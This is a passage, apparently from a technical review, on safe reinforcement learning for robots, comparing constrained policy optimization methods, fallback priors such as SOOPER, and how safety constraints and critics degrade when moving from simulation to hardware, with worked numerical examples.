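PID control did worse than the ordinary method in two of the four tasks. A violation rate of 50% doesn't by itself show that the policies were over budget, because a policy whose average cost equals the budget may also exceed it in about half of its episodes. The average cost is clearer evidence. In the button task it fell from 84 with the ordinary method to 69 with PID and 34 with ADRC, all above the usual limit of 25 in these benchmarks.

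The improvement depends on the learning algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues used DDPG or TD3, which learn from stored data, about 99% of episodes in the button task exceeded the limit under all three multiplier rules. On a simulated one-legged hopper trained with TRPO, ADRC reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 39% to 1%, but its average reward was a quarter lower than PID's.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

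Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimization (CPO). Before each update, the algorithm estimates the cost of possible new policies and looks for one whose estimated cost stays within the budget.

The estimate uses the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the extra future cost to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current one is then exactly

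$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi',\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

The average covers the states that the new policy would visit, with later states counting for less. The robot has not run that policy yet, so it has no data from those states. CPO instead uses the states that the current policy visited, which is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly. It therefore restricts each update to a trust region, in which the average difference between the current and new policies is at most $\delta$.

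CPO measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a policy sets one joint angle with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 radians, $\delta = 0.01$ lets the average command move by about 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. Each update then has to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{while} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

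where $A^{\pi_k}$ is the same kind of advantage for reward. A neural network has too many weights to solve this exactly, so CPO uses straight-line approximations for reward and cost. With $\Delta$ as the change in the weights, it solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{while} \quad \left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right) + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

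The vectors $g$ and $b$ describe how reward and cost change with each weight, and the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the weights affect the policy's behaviour.

Suppose a policy has only two weights and $H$ is the identity matrix, so the trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta} = 0.14$. The current cost is 24.5 and the budget is 25. Both weights raise the reward equally, but only the second raises the cost, by 1 for every 0.1 increase in the weight. Without the constraint, the best step raises each weight by 0.1, for a predicted cost of 25.5. CPO instead raises the first weight by 0.13 and the second by 0.05. This step has a predicted cost of exactly 25 and keeps 91% of the unconstrained step's predicted gain in reward. CPO computes this trade-off at every update, so there is no delay while a multiplier builds up.

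If the cost is already far over the budget, no step in the trust region may satisfy the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as much as it can:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

In the example, this step lowers the cost by 1.4. Starting from 45, the robot would need 15 updates to get back to 25, even if every prediction were correct. The recovery step only changes the weights between batches of episodes, so unlike a recovery policy, it can't rescue a robot that is about to fall.

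Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point, ant and humanoid. The agents were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe area, or were rewarded for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. However, the safe area had no walls, so an agent that left it incurred a cost and kept running, whereas a robot might be damaged. CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods has also been hard to reproduce. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym.

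### A guarantee that rules out nothing

*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts Lagrangian methods, which have no bound on violations during training, with CPO, which has a worst-case bound. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update meets CPO's conditions exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\;\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

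where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$. The square root is 0.141, and dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2 = 0.0001$ multiplies it by 10,000. The policy can therefore exceed its budget by up to 1,400. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. A robot that violated its constraint at every step of every episode would still satisfy the bound.

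The bound is so loose because it assumes that small changes in behaviour could lead the robot into the worst state and keep it there. Limiting the excess to 1 with the same $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_C$ would require a $\delta$ about two million times smaller. The policy could then move only 1/1,400 as far in each update, which would make learning impractically slow. A smaller $\epsilon_C$ also tightens the bound, but $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited, so nobody can measure it. The same term loosens the bound for Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic.

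Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is proven to keep every policy within the budget if the first one is. It replaces the trust region with a penalty on changing the policy, but when the discount factor is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the steps may be tiny. They therefore propose CPO as a practical version, without the strict guarantee.

### Errors from sampling and approximation

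Even the loose bound assumes exact averages, but the robot must estimate them from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the constraint allows crashes in at most 5% of episodes and the robot collects 20 episodes per update. A policy that crashes in 10% of episodes has a 39% chance of crashing at most once in 20, so it would often appear to meet the constraint.

A stricter budget makes the problem worse. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 episodes, a policy that crashes ten times as often still has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without a crash. The recorded costs are then all zero, so they give no information about which changes would make crashes more likely. As a robot becomes safer, it has fewer crashes to learn from.

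The linear approximations and the network that estimates the advantages introduce further errors. To limit them, CPO shortens its step until the sample estimates satisfy the constraint, but this check uses the same limited data. A bad step can leave the next policy violating the constraint, and if no step within the trust region can then satisfy it, the theorem no longer applies.

Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by training a model to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, then adding this probability to the cost function. In their simulations, the margin compensated almost completely for the approximation errors. It also gave the algorithm a signal before any violation occurred, though the model's predictions can be wrong in the same ways as a safety critic's.

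Later variants change how CPO gets back within the budget. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves the reward, then projects the policy onto the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trust region with penalties to deal with policies that are over budget because of a bad starting point or approximation errors. Because training is often unstable close to the limit, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds a reward for staying within the limit that applies before the policy reaches it. These changes can reduce violations, but they still rely on estimates from sampled data.

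### What newer methods guarantee before training ends

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) introduces a safety-biased trust region method for a cost budget of zero, where Lagrangian methods and CPO both do badly. The Lagrange multiplier can only rise, since the cost can never be below the budget, and CPO may spend most of its time on recovery steps. Suppose a robot can earn reward beyond a doorway but sometimes bumps into the frame. The quickest way to lower the cost is to avoid the doorway, so the robot may never learn to pass through it cleanly. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can happen to CPO in a two-state example.

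SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction possible in the trust region. It computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for safety, $\Delta_c$, and mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

$\mu$ is the smallest weight on safety that gives the required reduction in cost. In the two-weight example with a cost of 45, the reward step raises the cost by 1 and the safety step lowers it by 1.4. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.75$, the update has to lower the cost by 1.06, which gives $\mu = 0.85$. The cost then takes a third more updates to come down than with CPO's recovery steps, so the robot stays over its cost limit for longer but loses less reward.

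In theory, the cost never rises from one policy to the next and eventually reaches the lowest achievable value. But the proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an exact solution to each update, and it doesn't guarantee that any intermediate policy is within the budget. Wagner and colleagues explicitly exclude safe exploration from their scope because they expect training to take place in simulation or in a setting where harm is contained.

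Wagner and colleagues report the safety of the final policies in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. With SB-TRPO, a simulated hopper completed every episode without a violation, but a car that had to reach goals among many hazards did so in only 66% of episodes. In the same task, CPO's car avoided violations in 82% of episodes but earned negative reward. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding other safeguards when the policy is deployed.

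Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also improve safety in steps instead of forcing the policy straight into the safe set. At each update, their method first finds improved action choices that are closer to the safe set, without limiting them to what a neural network can represent. It then trains the network to copy those choices. They prove that this kind of method converges to the safe set and report greater stability early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are.

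A policy can violate its constraint many times before it converges to satisfying it. If each update cuts the excess by 10%, a policy that starts 20 over budget is still 7 over after ten updates and takes 29 updates to get within 1 of the budget. The excess could also grow if the policy poorly approximates the improved solution.

The method that Mestres and colleagues used for their humanoid and drone, called RSGF-RL (for robust safe gradient flow), has the most relevant guarantee for intermediate policies. Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the quantity to minimise, such as negative reward, and $V_1(\theta)$ the constraint, which is satisfied when it is zero or less. Each update moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction $\xi$ that solves

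$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \xi + \nabla V_0 \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{while} \quad \alpha V_1 + \nabla V_1^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The constraint works like a control barrier function, but it acts on the policy's weights instead of the robot's motion. The closer the policy is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach that limit. Suppose the limit on the crash probability is 5%, the current policy crashes in 1% of episodes, $\alpha = 1$ and the step size is 0.1. The gap of 4 percentage points may then shrink by at most a tenth, so the next policy may crash in at most 1.4% of episodes. The term with $\beta$ (unrelated to the fraction in SB-TRPO) accounts for curvature that a straight-line approximation would miss.

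A policy that starts safe stays safe at every update if the values are exact and the steps are small enough. Mestres and colleagues prove that when the values are estimated, all policies up to a chosen number of updates will, with high probability, exceed the limit by at most a certain margin. Designers could tighten the limit by that margin so that policies strictly meet the original one. However, the margin includes any systematic error in the estimates, which more data can't remove, and PPO's estimates have such errors.

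The proof also requires far more data than a robot could collect. Suppose designers want the guarantee to hold over 100 updates with 99% probability and accept sampling errors of up to 0.1 in the estimated crash probability. The proof then requires about 2,100 episodes per update just to estimate the constraint, or nearly 12 hours of movement at 20 seconds per episode. Estimating the gradients for a policy with 10,000 weights requires about 40 million episodes, even if no gradient component in any episode is larger than 1. Far fewer episodes may work in practice, but then the theorem no longer covers the result.

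If the first policy is unsafe, the proof guarantees only that its violation shrinks towards the margin. A robot learning to walk from scratch usually starts with an unsafe policy, because an untrained policy makes it fall.

### Where the training took place

Achiam, Stooke, Zhang, Wagner and their respective colleagues all ran their experiments in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues name real robots as future work. One obstacle to training on real robots is the amount of data required. Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, which would take 111 hours of uninterrupted movement at 50 commands per second. A single update used 20,000 steps, as many as the quadruped in *Gait in Eight* needed to learn to walk. Many of these algorithms also discard their data after each update because their estimates assume the data came from the current policy.

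Mestres and colleagues tested their policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid performing whole-body movements and a Crazyflie drone flying between waypoints without collisions. But both policies had learned in simulation and ran on the robots without further training. The tests are evidence about the finished policies and their transfer from simulation, which can itself cause constraint violations. They don't show whether the method would have kept either robot safe while it learned.

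Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a Lagrangian policy on a physical surgical robot and compared it with Recovery RL. The Lagrangian policy had fewer successes per constraint violation. Its multiplier changed only how the policy learned, so nothing stopped the tool from moving into an obstacle while it was learning.

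## Does starting from a simulator or recorded data make on-robot learning safer?

A policy prior is a cautious policy that a robot learns in a simulator or from recorded data before it starts learning on its own hardware. A good prior makes the first episode safer because the robot skips the stage in which an untrained network sends its motors almost random commands. But training then changes the policy and can make it worse than the prior. Methods that keep the original prior as a fallback have held a small race car's average safety penalty within a set limit throughout training. Their guarantees hold only if the prior is already safe on the real robot.

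### Why fine-tuning can ruin a good policy

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 training runs on three robots, each fine-tuning a policy trained in simulation. A Franka arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using a small greyscale image, a Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled car had to park at a marked spot. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its spot.

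The learning algorithm trains a value network, which estimates the future reward of each action, alongside a policy network, which shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. Because the value network learned in simulation, some of its estimates are too high for the real robot. The policy moves towards those actions, which take the robot into states that the data barely cover, where the estimates are even less reliable. Researchers who call this a "downward spiral" reproduced it with a simulated car whose physics differed mildly from the training model, and found that the overestimates spread as performance fell.

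Their analysis bounds how far an inaccurate value network can push a policy update away from the update that an accurate one would give:

$$\text{distortion} \le \beta_\pi\,\lVert C\rVert\,q^{M}\,\lVert e\rVert$$

Here $e$ is the value network's error, $q$ is the fraction of that error left after one value update, $M$ is the number of value updates per policy update, $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate, and $C$ describes how strongly errors in the value network affect the policy. If $q$ is 0.9, one value update before each policy update leaves 90% of the error, and 20 value updates leave about 12%. The formula assumes that each value update reduces the error.

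As and colleagues updated the policy network once for every 20 updates of the value network and lowered the policy's learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, training failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots.

The training data also mattered. If the simulator's data were still available, half of each training batch came from simulation at first, and that share fell to zero over five episodes. Otherwise, the robot ran the unchanged prior before any training, for 5,000 steps on the arm and the quadruped and 1,250 on the car. Without this warm start, performance dropped noticeably on the quadruped and the car, but the arm still learned well. The air hockey robot described earlier also recorded 100 episodes with an unchanged policy for the same reason. The recipe also carries over the training algorithm's internal state from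 simulation, so that state isn't reset before the first updates on the robot.

With the full recipe, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. But the study reports only reward, with no counts of falls, collisions or interventions, and people reset the robots and handled safety. A quadruped whose reward collapses is probably stumbling more, so a method that keeps its reward stable is likely to be safer. Reward is a weaker sign of safety for the car, which could get more reward by driving faster past an obstacle. SLowRL, which limits fine-tuning to a small correction, did count failures.

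### Keeping the prior as a fallback

SOOPER protects the robot from a bad update by training a copy of the prior policy and leaving the original unchanged. It hands control back to the original whenever the copy's next action could take the episode over its safety budget.

Several neural networks first learn from the same recorded steps to predict the robot's next state, its reward and its cost. The algorithm uses the spread of their predictions, $\sigma$, as a measure of uncertainty, much as UNISafe does. It then estimates the cost of taking a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ and following the prior from then on:

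$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(c_t + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right)\right]$$

The average is over trajectories simulated with the networks' mean prediction. The weight $\lambda$ adds a penalty for each step through unfamiliar states, which makes the estimate pessimistic. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the prior's cost under the worst model consistent with the data.

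While the robot moves, the computer keeps a running total $c_{<t}$ of the episode's cost so far. The learning policy may act only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior acts. If an action passes this check, the robot can still switch to the prior at the next step and, on average, finish within the budget.

Suppose a car has to pass between two tyres, its budget is 15, it has touched nothing so far, and there is no discounting. The numbers are illustrative:

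| Situation | Predicted cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 3 | 2 | 5 | Learning policy |
| Approaching the gap | 6 | 5 | 11 | Learning policy |
| Entering the gap | 7 | 9 | 16 | Prior |
| Entering the gap, 20 episodes later | 7 | 2 | 9 | Learning policy |

After 20 episodes, the car has collected more data near the gap, so the uncertainty has fallen and the same manoeuvre passes the check. The predicted cost is still 7, which could mean a 50% chance of a collision with a cost of 14. The check allows this because a car that has incurred no cost so far still has its whole budget.

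### Practising inside the learned model

The learning policy practises mostly in simulated episodes that the networks generate, where a crash does no damage. Each episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the prior, and the policy receives a reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior would still earn from there. If that estimate is 10 points for the prior's slow route, the policy learns to avoid the handover when it can earn 13 points without it, and to let the prior take over when it can earn only 8.

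The algorithm turns the constrained problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, so there is no Lagrange multiplier that could lag or oscillate. It also rewards the robot for visiting states where the networks' predictions differ. The data gathered there later lower the penalty for uncertainty, which allows the robot to try more.

Wendl and colleagues tested what the early endings contribute by letting simulated episodes continue past the handover. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving the race car, the trained policies kept producing high costs because their training did not account for the fallback. With the early endings, the prior took over less and less often. SOOPER's final reward therefore discourages reliance on the prior without a fixed penalty like the one Yang and colleagues chose for their quadruped.

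A fallback that can do the task also helps the robot learn. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and used a policy trained on the larger goal as the prior. A version whose hand-written fallback only braked also stayed within the budget, but it learned more slowly. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task in 200 episodes, whichever fallback protected them.

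### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem for SOOPER states that, with a probability the designers choose, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This guarantee depends mainly on two conditions.

The prior must already meet the budget on the real robot, or falling back on it will break the constraint. Designers can allow for a larger sim-to-real gap by making the prior more cautious, and this seems to reduce final performance very little. In a simulated navigation task with many obstacles, Wendl and colleagues started from three priors with different degrees of caution. All three runs stayed within the budget and ended with similarly good policies.

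The uncertainty must also be calibrated, which means that the robot's real behaviour lies within a known multiple of $\sigma$ from the mean prediction, for all states and actions at once. Neural networks don't guarantee this. If several networks learn only from a cart braking on a dry floor, they will all predict that it stops within 25 cm, and they will all be wrong when the floor is wet. Since their predictions barely differ, the uncertainty penalty is close to zero and the check lets the cart continue.

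The calibration proof also assumes limits on how sharply the robot's behaviour can change and a known bound on the function norm of its dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues could not derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge when they examined safe Bayesian optimization.

The theoretical value of $\lambda$ is also very large. Its formula is

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

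where $\bar{C}$ is roughly the highest cost per step, $d_s$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the multiple of $\sigma$ in the calibration condition and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise in the robot's motion. With the illustrative values $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_s = 7$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the weight is about 7,200. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 7 to the estimated cost at each step, and two or three such steps would use up a budget of 15. The prior would hardly ever give up control. In a simulated cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues tried several weights instead. Larger ones kept the policy within its budget more reliably, and smaller ones earned more reward.

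SOOPER also stayed within the budget in all the simulated tasks with a dynamics mismatch, even though some of the proof's assumptions failed. The proof assumes Gaussian noise added to the robot's motion, but the researchers disturbed the robot's commands, by up to a quarter of the distance from neutral to full command.

### A race car among tyres

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the steering and motion-capture cameras made the car hard to control. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and training continued on the real car in five runs. By the end, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior's reward, and the mean cost across runs stayed under the budget throughout training.

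This is direct evidence of safety during learning on a physical robot, which the constrained optimization methods in the previous section lacked. But a mean cost under the budget does not imply that the car never hit a tyre, or even that every run stayed within the budget. For example, if the budget is 15 and five runs have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 30 in some episode, the mean and its standard error are both 6. A plot of both would stay below 15 although one car had reached twice its budget.

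Some collisions also add little to the cost because of how it is defined. Wendl and colleagues define it as the car's kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so touching a tyre at 0.5 metres per second adds a sixteenth as much cost as hitting it at 2 metres per second. This is sensible for a toy car and rubber tyres, where a gentle touch does no harm. It would be a poor choice for a robot near people or fragile objects, unless the cost budget were close to zero.

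In a second experiment, the prior came from recorded data. The simulation-trained policy drove the real car for about ten minutes and recorded 25,000 steps. An offline algorithm learned a cautious policy from them by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward and adding an uncertainty penalty to the cost. Over five runs, SOOPER again improved on the prior, with the mean cost under the budget.

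### Checking every sampled model

SOOPER combines the networks' predictions into a single estimate with one penalty for uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead requires a policy to meet the budget in each of several models of the robot. If five models predict costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 for a new policy, the average is 8, but the policy fails a budget of 15 because one model predicts 18. The algorithm also tightens the budget slightly in case none of the models matches the robot exactly.

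Instead of adding an exploration bonus, the method requires each new policy to pass through states whose total uncertainty meets a minimum. The robot therefore explores only when it would learn too little from the policy that looks best. Once no safe policy can reach that minimum, exploration stops and the robot uses the best policy that meets the budget in every model.

The safety proof needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the real robot everywhere. With Gaussian processes, a sufficient number of samples is

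$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-d_s\left(\frac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that no sample is close enough, $d_s$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the function norm, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ shrinks. For seven state variables, as on the car, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $B = 2$, the formula asks for about 5.5 million samples even if $\phi(\zeta)$ is zero.

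Vignola and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough in practice in their simulated Gaussian process experiments. When they enforced the constraint only on the mean model, it was violated in both tasks. For the real car they used five neural networks, and they state that the theorem does not cover this version.

The hardware test followed the setup of Wendl and colleagues. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 steps of data, from which the algorithm learned its models and starting policy. The car then trained for 75 episodes, in three separate runs. Its reward rose above the starting policy's, and the mean cost stayed under the budget of 15, which was set to allow minor contact with the tyres. A comparison version that enforced the constraint only on the average prediction incurred higher costs during training. Both versions started from the same data, so the difference came from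 how they treated uncertainty afterwards.

In simulated tests, too, a good starting point did not always keep later policies safe. MBPO, a standard model-based method, started from the same recorded data but made no allowance for uncertainty in its constraint, and it exceeded the budget in some tasks.

The evidence from hardware is still narrow. Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich developed both methods and tested them on the same kind of car and task, but they did not compare the two on the car itself. A small car is also easier to stop safely than a walking robot.

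### Other ways to use a safe starting policy

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same group, has separate phases for exploring and earning reward. It assumes that the robot begins with at least one policy that meets the budget. In each of a fixed number of episodes, the robot runs the policy expected to reduce uncertainty most, chosen from those that meet the budget under every plausible model. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set of safe policies. The theory guarantees a near-optimal policy at the end but allows poor performance during the first phase. SOOPER avoids this by combining exploration and reward in one objective.

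With Gaussian processes, ActSafe never violated its safety constraints while exploring a simulated pendulum and cart-pole for ten episodes each. The same algorithm without pessimism about safety did violate them, although it ended with a higher reward. The version for camera images uses neural networks and needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations don't count. On a robot that receives 50 commands a second, the warm-up would take more than an hour, and the robot would need some other form of protection during that time.

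*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) introduces SAILR, which computes each action's cost advantage, meaning its extra cost relative to a backup policy. If this extra cost is too high, the backup policy acts instead and the learning policy receives a penalty. An ordinary algorithm without constraints can then do the training. In the experiments, the protected policy violated few or no constraints while it learned.

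A rule that judges actions one at a time lets small risks add up. If it allows any action that adds less than 0.001 to the expected cost, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ a policy can accumulate up to 0.1 in expected cost over an episode. SOOPER limits the sum directly by keeping a running total. SAILR's final performance also depends on how often the rule would have blocked the best policy. Wendl and colleagues criticise SAILR's theory for assuming that interventions eventually stop without giving conditions under which they do.

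### Who collects the first data

Learning from recorded data still requires a safe first policy to drive the robot during recording. In SOOPER's offline test on the car, that policy came from the simulator, so the prior learned from the data still depended on simulation. In a simulated navigation task, the offline prior learned from 2 million recorded steps, which would take about 11 hours to collect at 50 commands a second.

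Recordings of safe behaviour also contain few collisions, the same gap that weakens safety critics. A team with a toy car could collect collision examples cheaply by steering it into a tyre a few times, but a team with a full-size humanoid would have to get them from a simulator.

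## What happens to safety constraints and critics in the move from simulation to hardware?

A humanoid can learn in simulation from crashes that its builders can't afford on hardware, but those lessons hold only as far as the simulator matches the robot. Policies that stayed within their safety budget in simulation have exceeded it on a real car and a real quadruped. A safety critic's scores can also be wrong on the robot, even if the policy transfers well. Several methods reduce these failures, but each requires some knowledge of the robot before it first moves.

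### Why a policy that met its budget can exceed it

When a little more cost brings a little more reward, training moves the policy towards the cost limit, so a constrained policy tends to finish with very little of its budget unused. If the budget is 25 and the policy's cost in simulation is 24.5, a real floor that raises the cost by 5% puts the policy over budget at about 25.7. A policy with a simulated cost of 10 would stay within budget even if its cost doubled.

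The same thing happens with distances. The cart that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s. Suppose training rewards arriving quickly, so the policy learns to start braking 2.35 m from the wall, leaving 10 cm to spare. On the real cart, the camera and computer add 80 ms of delay that the simulator left out. The cart covers 0.24 m in that time, starts braking 2.11 m from the wall and hits it at 0.75 m/s. If the policy had aimed to stop 30 cm short, the cart would have stopped 6 cm from the wall.

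A missing delay is only one way a simulator can differ from hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes the gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator reproduces badly, and warns that transferring a policy can endanger the robot and people nearby. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, recommends that researchers report the gaps in observation, dynamics and actuation separately, a distinction that matters for the cart because it would crash even if its simulated dynamics were perfect.

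### Why a critic can fail separately

Suppose a safety critic scores the same cart's states, with distance and speed as its inputs. In the simulator, a cart 2.35 m from the wall at 3 m/s always stopped in time, so the critic learned a score near zero for that state. On the real cart, the same state leads to a crash, but the critic still gives it a score near zero because the delay isn't among its inputs.

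Fixing the policy does not fix the critic. If engineers made the cart brake earlier but kept the critic as an emergency alarm, the alarm would still come too late. The settings Thananjeyan and colleagues used on their surgical robot give about five steps of warning, or 250 ms at 20 commands a second. An unmodelled delay of 80 ms uses up about a third of that time.

The value networks that misled fine-tuning on hardware had the same weakness. Daneshmand and colleagues also encountered it when they adapted a walking policy but left its critic unchanged from simulation. These networks estimate reward rather than risk, but safety critics learn by much the same rule.

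Further training on the robot corrects a safety critic's overestimates of risk more easily than its underestimates. If the critic raises an alarm and the robot stays safe without an intervention, the recorded data show that the estimate was too high. Only an accident reveals an estimate that is too low, so training on safe runs will mostly lower the critic's risk estimates.

### Violations in simulation and on a real arm

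*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulated violations predict real ones. The study tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on simulated and real Franka arms. One task was to take an object out of crowded tableware without toppling or dropping anything, and the other was to open a drawer without knocking over the objects around it.

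Each model attempted both tasks in the original scene and in changed scenes, where the target had a new colour or the objects stood elsewhere. The 12 combinations of model, task and scene type each had 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on hardware. Across these combinations, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but simulated and real violation rates had almost no correlation (0.09).

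With only 12 points, both figures are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the violation rates runs from −0.5 to 0.6, but the one for success starts at about 0.7, so the contrast is unlikely to be an accident. The counts, added up over the three models, show where the simulation went wrong:

| Task | Scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded tableware | Original | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
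| Crowded tableware | Changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer | Original | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer | Changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

Total violations in the original scenes were similar, at 27 in simulation and 33 on hardware. In the changed scenes, there were 19 in simulation and 90 on hardware. Even in the original scenes, individual models' results shifted in different directions. In the drawer scene, one model's violations rose from 12 in simulation to 21 on the arm, while another's fell from 9 to 4.

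The tableware task produced no violations in simulation, so it could not show which models were safer. Leaving it out doesn't help, though, because the correlation for the drawer task alone is about 0.02. Success is probably easier to predict because the models' success rates differ so much. In the original tableware scene on the real arm, one model succeeded safely in 87% of attempts and another in 7%, and even a rough simulation can rank those two. Whether a gripper tips over a glass, however, may depend on a centimetre of clearance or the friction of the tabletop.

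Peng and colleagues matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately. A person judged violations on the real arm, whereas an automatic monitor with the exact positions of all objects detected them in simulation. The models learned by imitating safe demonstrations, with no cost budget or critic, so the study doesn't directly test what happens to a trained constraint. It is still good evidence that the violation rate in simulation can be a poor predictor of the rate on hardware.

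### A safety rate that held while collisions rose

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a policy in simulation to drive among eight cylindrical obstacles, then ran it 500 times on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory with the same layout.

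| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The safety rate hardly changed, but it is based on predicted motion, not a count of accidents. For each recorded state, the researchers calculated which commands the policy could output if every input were off by up to 0.01. They then used a simple model of the robot's motion to predict where each of nine of these commands would take it during one control interval. A state counts as safe if none of the nine is predicted to bring the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle.

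Most states in a run that ends in a collision pass this test, because the robot is in danger only at the end. On the Jackal, 91.0% of states in collision runs passed, compared with 99.9% in successful runs. If all runs had the same length, 8% collision runs and 92% successful runs would average 99.2%, the reported figure. The robot's behavior in the last second before a collision could therefore hardly have lowered the safety rate. The motion model also leaves out the actuation delays that He and colleagues list among the likely reasons for the lower success rate.

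The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline figures. Collisions became almost five times as common on the Jackal, and violations rose from 46 to 123 in 360 attempts on the Franka arm. The factor of five is uncertain because the simulated collision rate varied by 4.9 percentage points between training runs. The arm's violations rose only slightly in scenes it had been trained on, so the Jackal may have done better in absolute terms because its laboratory matched the training layout.

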